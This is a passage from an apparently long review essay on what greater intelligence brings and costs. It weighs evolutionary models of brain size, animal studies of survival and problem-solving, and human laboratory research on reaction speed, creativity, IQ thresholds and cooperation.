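The percentages give the share of challenges of each kind, not the share of brain growth that each kind explains. In the best-fitting scenario, only the ecological challenges pushed brain size up. Cooperation pushed it down, because a female who can rely on her partner's skill can manage with a smaller brain. The model leaves out other ways cooperation might reward intelligence, such as more intelligent people cooperating better, as they do in some laboratory games. Contests between individuals sometimes produced large brains, but with bodies that were too small. When such contests became common, energy could be so hard to win from clever rivals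 that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and females bred early instead. This is a problem for Humphrey's ratchet, which collapses in some versions of the model. McElreath (2018) explains in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that rivals can match every gain in skill, whereas an ecological challenge does not get harder in response. The cognitive niche theory relies on much the same asymmetry.

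The role of ecological challenges in the model does not show that large brains evolved for invention, however, because the model does not distinguish skills that a female invented from skills she learned by copying. Human-sized brains also appeared only when returns diminished slowly, so that young females who already had many skills still gained much from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have had this effect, because a child surrounded by skilled adults always has something worthwhile left to learn. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), a later version of the model, again attributes the growth of the brain to more ecological challenges combined with more slowly diminishing returns. The result therefore counts against rivalry as the cause of large brains but is consistent with either the cognitive or the cultural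 niche.

A fitted model can show that certain conditions would be enough to produce the observed outcome if its assumptions hold, but not that those conditions existed. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) makes clear that the percentages came from matching the model to known brain and body sizes, and that there are few independent data to check them against. The same method gives Neanderthals 80% ecological and 20% cooperative challenges, which would mean that modern humans solved problems together twice as often as Neanderthals did. Archaeologists might one day be able to test that. McElreath praises the approach because anyone can inspect the biological assumptions when a prediction fails. He also warns that some results depend on details such as exactly how skill translates into offspring, that the model does not include culture itself, and that it applies only to humans.

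### Which theories fit the two-benefit claim

All of these theories are compatible with the weak claim that intelligence brings efficiency and creative problem-solving, and Dennett's ladder explains why the two so often occur together. The idea of improvisational intelligence best supports the stronger claim that these are the main benefits, because it holds that the decisive advantage is a new method that others cannot counter in time. Pinker's version supports that claim less, since it makes cooperation and language equally important. Humphrey, Dunbar, Miller, and Mercier and Sperber put a social benefit first. Godfrey-Smith's theory is neutral but most naturally describes judgement.

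The cultural niche hypothesis is the most serious challenge to the claim that greater intelligence mainly brings efficiency and creative problem-solving. Kayaks, tailored parkas and detoxified manioc are new solutions, and many of them save labour, so efficiency and new solutions may well be the main gains for a whole population over many generations. But if Boyd and colleagues are right, no single person invented most of these solutions, and a cleverer individual would have gained more by choosing better people to copy than by inventing more. The claim would then fit what human groups have achieved better than what greater intelligence does for the person who has it.

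## Evidence from animals on what intelligence brings and costs

Biologists have looked for the benefits of intelligence in animals in three ways. They compare species with larger and smaller brains, they breed animals for larger brains or faster learning, and they test wild animals and record how long each one lives or how many young it raises. Comparisons can cover hundreds of species, but species differ in many other ways that may explain a correlation. Breeding experiments can show cause and effect, because the researchers decide which animals reproduce. But laboratory animals are usually safe and well fed, so an ability that would save them in the wild may not help them in the laboratory. Animals in field studies face real dangers, but one that does well in a test may survive because it is healthier rather than cleverer.

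### Longer lives and slower breeding

About half of all spruce grouse die in an average year, compared with about 10% of cockatoos, according to Harvard University's *big brains better for birds* (2007). Cockatoos have much larger brains for their size. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) found that, across 236 bird species, those with larger brains relative to their bodies lose fewer adults each year. This fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that a large brain protects an animal against hard times by letting it change its behaviour.

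Most later comparisons agree. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* and *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* both link larger brains to longer lives. In primates, *Slowly but Surely* reports that the young of larger-brained species survive better, even though they take longer to reach breeding age and so have more time to die. Marsupials are an exception. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found that litter size was the only clear correlate of brain size, with larger-brained species having smaller litters.

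Large brains and long life could also be correlated because a long life makes a large brain worth growing, since an animal that lives for decades has more time to use what it learns. Harvard University reports that the researchers cautioned that they had no unambiguous proof that birds change their behaviour in response to challenges. Small-brained birds can also do well in difficult places. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* notes that grouse, for example, live all year in cold, changeable northern habitats. Even if large brains do save lives, death rates don't show how. A bird that finds a new way to get food in a hard winter has solved a problem creatively, and one that correctly judges which cat is dangerous has benefited from better judgement, but both count simply as survivors.

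Gonzalez-Voyer, Gonzalez-Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, found that mammal species with relatively larger brains face a greater risk of extinction today. Their data covered about a tenth of living mammal species, according to Inside Science. The effect is mostly indirect, because larger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, which slows their population growth. Among primates, larger brains were also directly associated with greater vulnerability.

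Individuals can therefore live longer in a species that is more likely to die out. In an invented example, for every 100 adults, one species loses 50 a year and can raise up to 100 replacements, while a larger-brained species loses 10 and can raise up to 20. If hunters kill another 15 per 100 each year in both species, the first loses 65 and can still replace them. The second loses 25, more than it can replace, and shrinks, although its members still live longer. Parrots seem to be in a similar position, since longer-lived parrot species are more often threatened. The extra risk comes from the time and energy needed to grow a large brain, so it isn't evidence against any particular benefit of having one.

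### Novel problems, learning and self-control

Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024) tested 203 birds of 15 species to find out which mental abilities go with large brains (*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*). All were passerines, or perching birds, which make up about half of all bird species. The researchers caught 13 of the species, including blue jays and starlings, at a field station in New York State. The other two were domesticated zebra finches and canaries. Each bird lived alone in a cage and took four kinds of test over six days.

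In the problem-solving test, a bird had to reach food by pulling a cork lid from a flask, flipping a lid off a container, piercing a sheet of foil, or dragging a container out of an enclosure by a stick. It had no training and got up to ten five-minute tries at each task. Its score was the average number of tries it needed. In the associative learning test, the researchers counted how many trials a bird took to learn that food was always under a lid of one colour, such as yellow, and never under another, such as green. A day later they swapped the colours and counted how many trials it took to relearn, which is called reversal learning. In the self-control test, the bird could see food inside a transparent tube and had to go round to the open end without first pecking at the wall.

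Audet and colleagues then compared each species' results with its brain size and with published reports of birds doing something new in the wild. Some of these reports describe new foods. Others describe technical innovations, meaning new ways of getting food, such as British tits piercing milk-bottle tops to drink the cream. Species that are studied more tend to have more such reports, so the researchers adjusted for the number of articles on each species.

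Species that solved the problems in fewer tries had more technical innovations and larger brains, in absolute terms and relative to body size. Associative learning, reversal learning and self-control were not reliably related to technical innovation or brain size. Problem-solving was not associated with eating new foods, which may only require a broad diet. Shy birds tended to solve fewer problems, but the main results remained after the researchers accounted for shyness, fear of new objects, body condition and several other factors.

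These results favour creative problem-solving over efficiency as the main benefit of intelligence. Opening an unfamiliar container takes creativity because the bird must find a method it did not already have. Learning a colour in fewer trials is a gain in efficiency, since every bird ends up knowing the same thing. If large brains were useful mainly for efficiency, the larger-brained species should have learned the colours faster, but they showed no clear sign of doing so. The birds' creativity need not have involved much insight, however. Audet and colleagues suggest that success depended on trying many different movements, so a bird that pecks, pulls and pushes at everything may find a solution without foreseeing it.

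Fifteen species are a small sample for ruling out links between brain size and the other abilities. On a logarithmic scale, the link between problem-solving and absolute brain size was −0.59, meaning that larger-brained species needed fewer tries. For reversal learning it was −0.28, but the plausible range ran from −0.62 to 0.07, so the true link could be as strong as the one for problem-solving. The absence of a link with the other three tests is more convincing for innovation in the wild. Its link with problem-solving was −0.20, and none of the plausible ranges for the other tests reached that figure.

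Other animals may also differ from these birds. Audet and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 primate species in which self-control did correlate with brain size and innovation, and another of 39 carnivore species in which larger-brained animals were better at opening puzzle boxes. In their own tests, the birds could hear but not see each other, and no task required outwitting a rival or copying a companion. The study therefore compares invention with learning speed and self-control, but cannot show whether invention matters more than social benefits or social learning.

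The scores of the 203 individual birds also showed no clear sign of a general factor like the one in human test scores. Birds that did well on one kind of test did not consistently do well on another, except on the two colour tasks, which used the same apparatus. At least in these species, intelligence may be several separate abilities with different uses.

### Breeding for larger brains and faster learning

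The most thorough breeding experiment, described in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), used guppies, small tropical fish. The researchers couldn't weigh a live guppy's brain, so they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and measured their brains. They bred large-brained lines from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and small-brained lines from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest. They started with three groups of 75 pairs, and after two generations the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in relative brain size by 9%.

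In a number test, females learned to find food by swimming towards a card with either two or four symbols. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no clear difference for males. The researchers suspected that food was the wrong reward for males, whose breeding success depends mainly on finding mates. They therefore put 36 males from the third generation, whose brains differed in size by almost 14%, through a maze once a day for two weeks, with a female at the end.

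On the first day, large-brained and small-brained males took about equally long. Over the last three days, large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and small-brained males 86. Both groups left the starting area equally quickly, and earlier trials had found no difference in swimming speed, so the most likely explanation is that large-brained males learned faster. This is a clear gain in efficiency, because they reached the same goal in less time. It also shows that a null result can come from the choice of task, because in an earlier test with a food reward, males from these lines had seemed to gain nothing from larger brains.

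In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal and colleagues put large-brained and small-brained guppies from these lines in artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies in the wild. Over five months, large-brained females had a 13.5% higher survival rate than small-brained females, but males gained no clear benefit from larger brains. Large-brained males tend to be more colourful, so they may have been easier for a predator to spot.

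Larger brains also had disadvantages. The large-brained lines produced fewer young, and their guts were smaller, by 8% in females and 20% in males. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) tested whether the fish compensated by eating more or digesting their food better. They found no reliable difference in either, although large-brained females ate more on average, and data from only 12 tanks could easily miss a modest difference. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks. The two lines were about the same size by age two, but slow early growth is risky for a wild guppy because small fish are easier for predators to eat.

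The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability rather than brain size. They gave the flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one made bitter with quinine. Several hours later they offered the same flavours without quinine and let the flies lay eggs. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which flavour to avoid had more descendants. By about the fifteenth generation, the flies were markedly better at avoiding the flavour that had been bitter.

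Better learning made the flies less successful in other ways. Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues (2012) recount in *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* that the flies' larvae competed less well and the adults had shorter lives. In one comparison, adult lifespan fell by about 15%. In the same study, flies from lines bred for long life learned less well when young. Because the trade-off appeared in both directions, the shorter lives are less likely to have been an accident of inbreeding.

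Both sets of experiments show that better learning can evolve within a few years and that it has drawbacks for the animals. They tell us less about whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks outside the laboratory, which is still unknown, according to *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* A small gut does little harm to a guppy that is fed regularly, and learning is unusually useful to a fly that always meets the same two jellies. Like Godfrey-Smith, Niemelä and colleagues expect the benefits of flexible behaviour to outweigh its drawbacks only where conditions vary, but not too unpredictably.

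### Better performers in the wild

If the benefits of cleverness outweigh its drawbacks in nature, clever animals should live longer or raise more young than others of their species. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) gathered every study they could find that tested animals and later recorded these outcomes. The 45 studies covered 26 species, mostly birds, and reported 211 relationships between a test result and a measure of success. Of these, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Animals that scored higher on the tests fared better in 48 cases and worse in 14.

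Chance would produce about ten significant results among 211 tests at the usual 5% threshold, with roughly as many negative as positive. The 48 positive results are far more than that, so it would be wrong to conclude that cleverness makes no difference. But they probably overstate its benefits. Studies with more animals were less likely to report an effect, which suggests that journals published small studies that found an effect by luck and not those that found none. About 70% of the significant results applied only under certain conditions, such as to one sex or age group, and none of the researchers had registered their predictions in advance. Madden and colleagues had planned a meta-analysis, which would combine effect sizes, but they counted results instead because they decided that the studies could not support robust conclusions.

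In the review, after adjustment for other differences between studies, the chance of finding a significant relationship with intelligence was about 43% for measures of survival and 9% for measures of reproduction. Effects were also more common for broad abilities such as problem-solving and innovation than for narrow ones such as learning a shape. This fits the results of Audet and colleagues, although a broad test may simply draw on more abilities, any one of which could be useful.

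Mountain chickadees are one of the clearest examples of an animal benefiting from intelligence. These small North American birds hide thousands of seeds in autumn and must find them again in winter. In a study published in 2019, Benjamin Sonnenberg, Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues tested wild chickadees in California with sets of eight feeders, only one of which would open for each bird. Young birds that visited fewer wrong feeders while learning which was theirs were more likely to survive their first winter. A better memory helps a bird choose the right place, which is judgement, and saves it searching, which is efficiency. This benefit is hard to describe as invention, because the bird already knows how to hide and recover seeds.

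Great tits that were better at solving problems laid more eggs but did not raise more young. According to Niemelä and colleagues, the better problem-solvers were more sensitive to disturbance and abandoned their nests more often. The researchers may therefore have reduced the benefit by disturbing the nests. If so, unstudied great tits might gain more from solving problems, although predators and other animals also disturb nests.

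In *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden and other colleagues trained young pheasants to find food under one colour, switched the colours, and later released the birds into the wild. Unexpectedly, the birds that were slow to unlearn the first colour lived longer. Perhaps changing a habit quickly is a mistake where the old habit still works most of the time. In *Behavioral flexibility* (2020), Lea, Chow and colleagues describe a similar case in shags, diving seabirds that often return to the same patch of open sea to fish. Females that were more consistent in where they fished tended to hatch their eggs earlier and were in better condition. So a test that rewards fast changes of behaviour may give high scores to animals whose judgement is worse suited to where they live.

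Field studies of small mammals also find more than one way to survive. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023, *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*) tested 198 grey mouse lemurs and then followed their survival. Lemurs that did better on the mental tests lived longer, but so did heavier ones and more adventurous ones, and the adventurous lemurs tended to do worse on the tests. Gathering information carefully and exploring boldly seem to be alternative strategies. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023, *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*) studied 143 striped mice in southern Africa and found that problem-solving and self-control were associated with longer survival, while a combined score for general intelligence was not. Self-control thus seems to matter for these mice's survival, even though it was not linked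 to brain size among the passerines.

Field studies could easily miss a real benefit. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* points out that they typically last only two or three years, while an ability might matter mainly in one harsh winter per decade. For example, *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey*, a study of 486 small birds in Finland, found that the birds pygmy owls caught had heads 2–7% smaller than those they did not catch, but only when the risk of being eaten was high. In social species, a few skilled animals may also find food for everyone. This reduces the difference between clever individuals and their companions, so comparing individuals can show no benefit even if the whole group would starve without its cleverest members.

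### Persistence and mass extinctions

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), Klotz argues that flexible, human-like intelligence may be a poor survival strategy for a species, whatever it does for individuals. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts before it goes extinct, because this standard applies to all organisms and doesn't favour clever ones. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria have lasted billions.

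Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. After an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of all species died out. Researchers have found that animals were more likely to survive if they were small, had broad diets, burrowed or lived in water, but Klotz notes that intelligence is not on their list. The mammals that survived had modest brains, and large brains evolved only later, as mammals took over the niches that dinosaurs had left. He also argues that humans are the only species that has endangered itself through its own abilities, for instance by inventing nuclear weapons. He calls this the existential risk paradox and extends it to artificial general intelligence.

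The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a whole group of species against a single one. No living species of horseshoe crab is anywhere near 450 million years old. Humans belong to old groups too, such as the mammals, which are about 200 million years old, and the vertebrates, which are over 500 million. Klotz also chooses his examples from lineages that survived. Trilobites had no general intelligence either, and they died out after about 270 million years. Body size matters too. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* reports that large mammal species and genera have tended not to last as long as small ones. A fair test of how intelligence affects survival would compare related animals of similar size.

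Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate was changing rapidly and human hunters were spreading across the world. Living species had brains 53% larger than extinct species of the same body size, after the researchers allowed for differences between major groups of mammals. The figure fell to 14% when they took the whole family tree into account, so much of the gap reflects the loss of small-brained groups such as the giant sloths. Even so, adding brain size to body size improved predictions of which species survived.

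Fossil carnivores show the same pattern. According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, the ecologist Eric Abelson found that over 40 million years, doubling brain size considerably reduced the odds of extinction for most species, though it made little difference for the largest tenth. Among mammals alive today, both Abelson and Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues find that larger brains go with a higher risk of extinction. Abelson thinks this is because humans have changed which species are at risk. That can't be the whole explanation, because humans were already hunting during the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied. Perhaps many of the most vulnerable small-brained species are already gone, and slow reproduction is now the main weakness of those that remain.

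These findings don't cover the great mass extinctions, where Klotz's case is stronger. But even there, the fact that intelligence isn't on the list of useful traits is only weak evidence that it made no difference, because much of the research on which animals survive mass extinctions concerns clams, snails and other shelled sea creatures, and fossils rarely preserve the shape of a brain. In 2021 Christopher Torres and colleagues proposed that the enlarged forebrain of the ancestors of modern birds might have helped them survive the asteroid when other dinosaurs did not. They based this largely on the skull of one extinct seabird, so it is only a possibility, but it leaves the question open.

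It is also doubtful that any species in those extinctions was intelligent enough to test whether intelligence helps a species survive. Klotz concedes that none could have foreseen or deflected an asteroid, and that a more advanced intelligence might do better, but he calls this speculative because it has never been tested. The lack of a test also weakens his own conclusion, because the extinctions cannot show that advanced intelligence fails to protect a species if no species had it. The fossils can show that being somewhat cleverer than other animals does not give much protection when the food supply collapses worldwide.

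The existential risk paradox rests on a single species, and milder versions of it occur without much intelligence. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska, where they had no predators. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had stripped the island of most of its lichen, their winter food. After one severe winter only 42 were left, and the herd eventually died out. The reindeer destroyed only their own population, whereas nuclear weapons could threaten people everywhere at once. Klotz is right that this wider danger comes from the same ability that makes people successful. Creative problem-solving gave people great power over their surroundings, and the danger is large because that power is.

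## Laboratory studies of speed, brain economy, creativity and cooperation

Psychologists can give hundreds of people the same intelligence test and then measure how fast they react, how much energy their brains use, how many ideas they have and how well they cooperate. Because everyone does the same tasks under the same conditions, these studies can separate benefits of intelligence that are hard to tell apart in ordinary life. But most of the studies report only correlations, and the tasks are short, artificial and matter little to the participants.

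### Speed and brain energy

In a typical reaction-time test, a person watches a row of lights and presses the button under whichever one comes on. Almost nobody makes mistakes, so people differ only in how long they take. Higher scorers on intelligence tests tend to be faster. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 172 studies and 53,542 people, and describes the correlations it found as strong. That seems overstated, since Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon, who published the meta-analysis in 2008, found an average correlation of about −0.24 (negative because higher scorers took less time). With a correlation of that size, someone in the top half for intelligence has roughly a 58% chance of being in the faster half.

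Some psychologists conclude that people are intelligent because their brains are fast. A quick thinker might finish a calculation before forgetting the first number. But if speed were the cause, training people to be faster should also improve their performance on other mental tasks. Schirner and colleagues note that training in speed does not carry over to tasks people have not practised. They also report that slow reactions predict an earlier death, and that reaction time accounts statistically for two-thirds of the link between intelligence and mortality. Perhaps reaction times and intelligence test scores both partly reflect how well the brain and the rest of the body are working.

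More intelligent people's brains may also use less energy. In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and his colleagues had eight volunteers work on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test made up of patterns with a missing piece. A PET scanner then showed how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, each region had used. The people who solved more puzzles had used less glucose, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.84 depending on the region. Haier's explanation, that intelligent brains reach the same result with less activity, became known as the neural efficiency hypothesis.

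With only eight people, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the weaker ones could easily be due to chance. Later studies used many more people and other ways of measuring brain activity. Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed them in 2009 and concluded that the hypothesis holds mainly for easy and moderately difficult tasks, and mostly in the frontal parts of the brain. On hard tasks, higher scorers sometimes showed more brain activity. The predicted pattern appeared more often in men on spatial tasks and in women on verbal ones.

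Low brain activity may also result from good performance rather than cause it. Haier's group scanned people before and after several weeks of practising Tetris. Their scores rose more than sevenfold, while their brains used less glucose during play. The brain activity of a person who finds a puzzle easy may resemble that of someone who has practised it.

Even where the hypothesis holds, the energy saved is tiny. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If one person's brain used 10% less than another's during an hour of puzzles, it would save less than two kilocalories, about as much as in half a gram of sugar. Evolutionary theories of intelligence have to explain the large amount of energy a big brain uses over a lifetime, but hardly anyone would notice the saving from more efficient thinking. Any practical benefit of neural efficiency is more likely to be that the person tires less or can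 think about something else at the same time.

### Easy and hard puzzles

Schirner and colleagues found that people with a higher general factor of intelligence are faster on easy problems but slower on hard ones. The data came from 1,176 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-mapping study. On two simple speed tests, people with a higher general factor did better, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25. The participants also did up to 24 matrix puzzles of increasing difficulty, with no time limit. On these, people with a higher general factor typically took longer to reach a correct answer, with a correlation of 0.5.

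This could have been because higher scorers got further into the test. The puzzles became harder, and the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so only people who did well saw the most time-consuming ones. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers were quicker to answer the first eight correctly and slower on the other sixteen.

They suggest that a hard puzzle consists of several smaller ones, so a person who commits to an answer before solving all of them will often be wrong. Suppose a person has to choose between two answers and each clue points to the right one 60% of the time. Someone who decides after one clue will be right 60% of the time. Taking longer to gather five clues and following the majority raises this to 68%, and doing the same with 21 clues raises it to 83%.

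To find out how brains might differ in this way, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of 650 participants' brains. In the models, more synchronised activity between brain regions made decisions slower and more accurate. Scans of the participants gave only weak support. People whose brain regions were more synchronised at rest took slightly longer over the puzzles (a correlation of 0.13), but synchronisation was unrelated to the general factor. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that many other mechanisms could produce the same data.

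Guessing may also explain part of the difference in times. The analysis counted only correct answers, but the puzzles were multiple-choice, so a person who gave up on a hard one and quickly guessed would sometimes be right. Some low scorers' fast answers were probably lucky guesses. Higher scorers may also have been more willing to keep trying.

Whatever the reason, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is simply speed. Higher scorers are more efficient on problems that almost everyone can solve, because there they can only gain time. On hard puzzles they take longer, but find correct answers that others miss. Choosing the correct answer from the several printed options is a matter of judgement, although finding the hidden rule behind the pattern is closer to creative problem-solving.

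### Scoring ideas

Most research on intelligence and creativity uses tests of divergent thinking, which is the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the best-known kind, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object. Someone given a newspaper might suggest swatting flies, killing wasps, lining a birdcage, making a carnival mask and hiding from an acquaintance on the train. Fluency is the number of ideas, here five. Flexibility is the number of different types of idea, which would be four if the scorer counted swatting flies and killing wasps as one type. Elaboration is the amount of detail the person gives. Judges usually score originality by rating how unusual or clever the ideas are.

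Older studies often counted an idea as original if nobody else in the sample had it. This favours people who write long lists, since someone with 20 ideas is more likely to have a unique one than someone with five. It also makes the score depend on how many other people took the test.

In 2005 Kyung Hee Kim combined the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.174 between intelligence and divergent thinking, which means they shared only about 3% of their variation. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies and 34,610 people, and found an average of 0.25. Their figure was higher because they corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Without this correction, old and new studies gave much the same result.

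Intelligence was more closely related to how original people's ideas were than to how many they had. The correlation was only 0.20 for the number of ideas (fluency), but it rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 under the conditions that most favoured a link, such as a test-like setting, an instruction to be creative and a score for originality. When researchers presented the same kind of task as a game with no time limit, the correlation almost disappeared. Perhaps people who are used to doing well on tests try harder when they know they are taking one. Or perhaps nobody has much reason to try hard in a game, so differences in ability do not show.

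It is unclear whether intelligence and divergent thinking are separate. In *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, Warne, Golightly and Black (2022) compared nine models, chosen in advance, of how tests of the two might be related, and none fitted the data well. Some researchers count divergent thinking as a part of intelligence. If they are right, a correlation between the two measures how closely one part of intelligence is related to the rest, and is little evidence of what intelligence brings.

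Many intelligence tests already include unfamiliar puzzles, so higher scorers are almost bound to be better at solving them. Divergent-thinking tasks, such as listing uses for a newspaper, overlap less with intelligence tests, but they measure only part of what creative problem-solving requires. They also give people credit for uses they remember rather than invent, such as lining a birdcage. In *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence test scores and creative achievement over a lifetime.

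### The threshold hypothesis

Many psychologists have believed that intelligence helps creativity only up to a certain level, usually put at an IQ of 120. If this threshold hypothesis were true, creative problem-solving could hardly be a main benefit of greater intelligence for people already above that level.

The threshold hypothesis is often attributed to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, but according to Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, he proposed that a high IQ was almost necessary for producing many varied ideas but not sufficient. On a graph, the scores would form a triangle, with few creative people at low IQs and a wide range of creativity at high ones. Average creativity could still rise with IQ across the whole range. Guilford and a colleague looked for a threshold in their own data, found none and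 rejected the hypothesis.

The traditional test for a threshold splits people at an IQ of 120 and compares the correlation between IQ and creativity in the two groups. It tends to show a threshold even when there isn't one. Suppose every extra IQ point adds the same amount of creativity at every level, and the overall correlation is 0.25. The correlation would be about 0.21 below 120 but only about 0.10 above it, because IQs above 120 are bunched closely together and other influences account for more of the differences in creativity. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that intelligence matters less above 120.

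Despite this bias, Kim's meta-analysis found similar correlations below an IQ of 120 (0.235) and above it (0.201), although combining study averages is a crude way to look for a threshold. Weiss and colleagues treated intelligence as a continuous scale and found no threshold in either of two samples, of 456 and 438 people. But in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* (2017), Shi, Wang and colleagues found thresholds among 568 Chinese children at an IQ of about 109 for fluency and flexibility, and about 117 for originality.

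The largest of these studies, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026), tested 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 in a Hong Kong enrichment programme. It also found that the link between IQ and the number of ideas on the uses test weakened, but at an IQ of about 102 rather than 120. Below that level, ten more IQ points went with about one more idea. Above it, they went with less than a third of an idea, a smaller but still statistically significant increase. This is diminishing returns rather than a threshold above which more intelligence stops helping.

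Even the bend is uncertain. The average IQ in the sample was almost 120, so only about a tenth of the students would have scored below 102, and the steep part of the curve depends on them. On the measure Chiang and colleagues used to choose between models, the bent line did only slightly better than a straight one, although a separate statistical test supported the bend and it appeared in every age group. They also counted only the number of ideas, which is the score least related to intelligence and doesn't show whether the cleverest children had better ideas. A child can write down only so many ideas in a few minutes, so the flattening may partly reflect the time limit.

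### Cooperation in a repeated game

Intelligence may also help people cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. Defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

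Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. After each round, the same pair had a three in four chance of playing another, so players could expect three more rounds on average. Suppose two players each cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. If they keep cooperating, each can expect 192 points over an average of four rounds. A player who instead defects in the first round gains 2 extra points in that round but earns only 25 in each later round, for an expected total of 125.

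College students took an intelligence test and returned two days later to play. The researchers put higher and lower scorers into separate groups that were otherwise very similar. Within each group, players played with one partner after another. They couldn't talk, so they could propose cooperation only by cooperating. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2014, Proto and colleagues reported that both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose until it was almost complete in the higher-scoring groups, but declined in the lower-scoring ones.

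The two likely explanations were that higher scorers thought of better strategies or that they made fewer mistakes in carrying out the same ones. Proto and colleagues considered the second more likely in such a simple game, because a typical college student can see that both players gain from cooperating. They compared the mistakes to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which a person knows and can state a rule but fails to apply it. In one experiment on goal neglect, people read out letters from one side of a screen and had to switch sides when a minus sign appeared. Lower scorers were more likely to keep reading from the same side, even though they knew what the sign meant.

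Small lapses can ruin cooperation because it takes two people to sustain it. Suppose each player sticks to the plan in 98% of rounds. A pair will then get through four rounds without a lapse 85% of the time. If each player's rate drops to 90%, that falls to 43%. Each lapse may also provoke retaliation, and players who have just been betrayed may be warier of their next partner.

Other games support this explanation. In the stag hunt, two players who both choose the stag get 48 points each, and a player who switches to the hare gets only 25. Neither player can gain by switching, so Proto and colleagues predicted that the groups would do equally well once they had coordinated. As they expected, intelligence mattered most in games where taking a small immediate gain meant losing a larger later one. It mattered little in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which matches were likely to end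 sooner and cooperation was worth less. Higher scorers therefore were not simply kinder. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also affected how much people cooperated, but only temporarily.

It is debatable whether this is a social benefit or just good judgement. Both groups had the same two options and about the same number of rounds, so the gain was neither efficiency nor creative problem-solving. The extra points came from cooperating with another person, so the benefit was social by the definition used here. But it depended largely on the ability to resist an immediate gain of 2 points, which would also help someone living alone who was tempted to eat the grain saved for planting. Replacing the partners with a simple machine that copies each player's last move could test this. If higher scorers still gained as much, they would not need any special understanding of other minds.

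However, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players were told about each other's intelligence. Higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, higher scorers tried to force the one they wanted, at least when the difference in payoffs was small. So intelligence can bring gains from cooperation, but some of those gains depend on having partners who also cooperate well and are not known to have scored lower.

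### Clever groups and clever members

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, found only a weak link between the intelligence of a group's members and how well the group did, which is surprising if intelligence helps pairs to cooperate. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, planning a shopping trip and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, so the researchers calculated a collective intelligence factor, or c, the way psychologists calculate the general factor for individuals.

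In the first study, groups of three finished by playing checkers against a computer. Their performance had a correlation of 0.52 with c, but only 0.18 with the members' average intelligence, which was not statistically significant. In the second study, the final task was an architectural design problem. Intelligence scores predicted the results of 63 people who worked on it alone, with a correlation of 0.33. When groups did it, the members' average intelligence again did not significantly predict the results.

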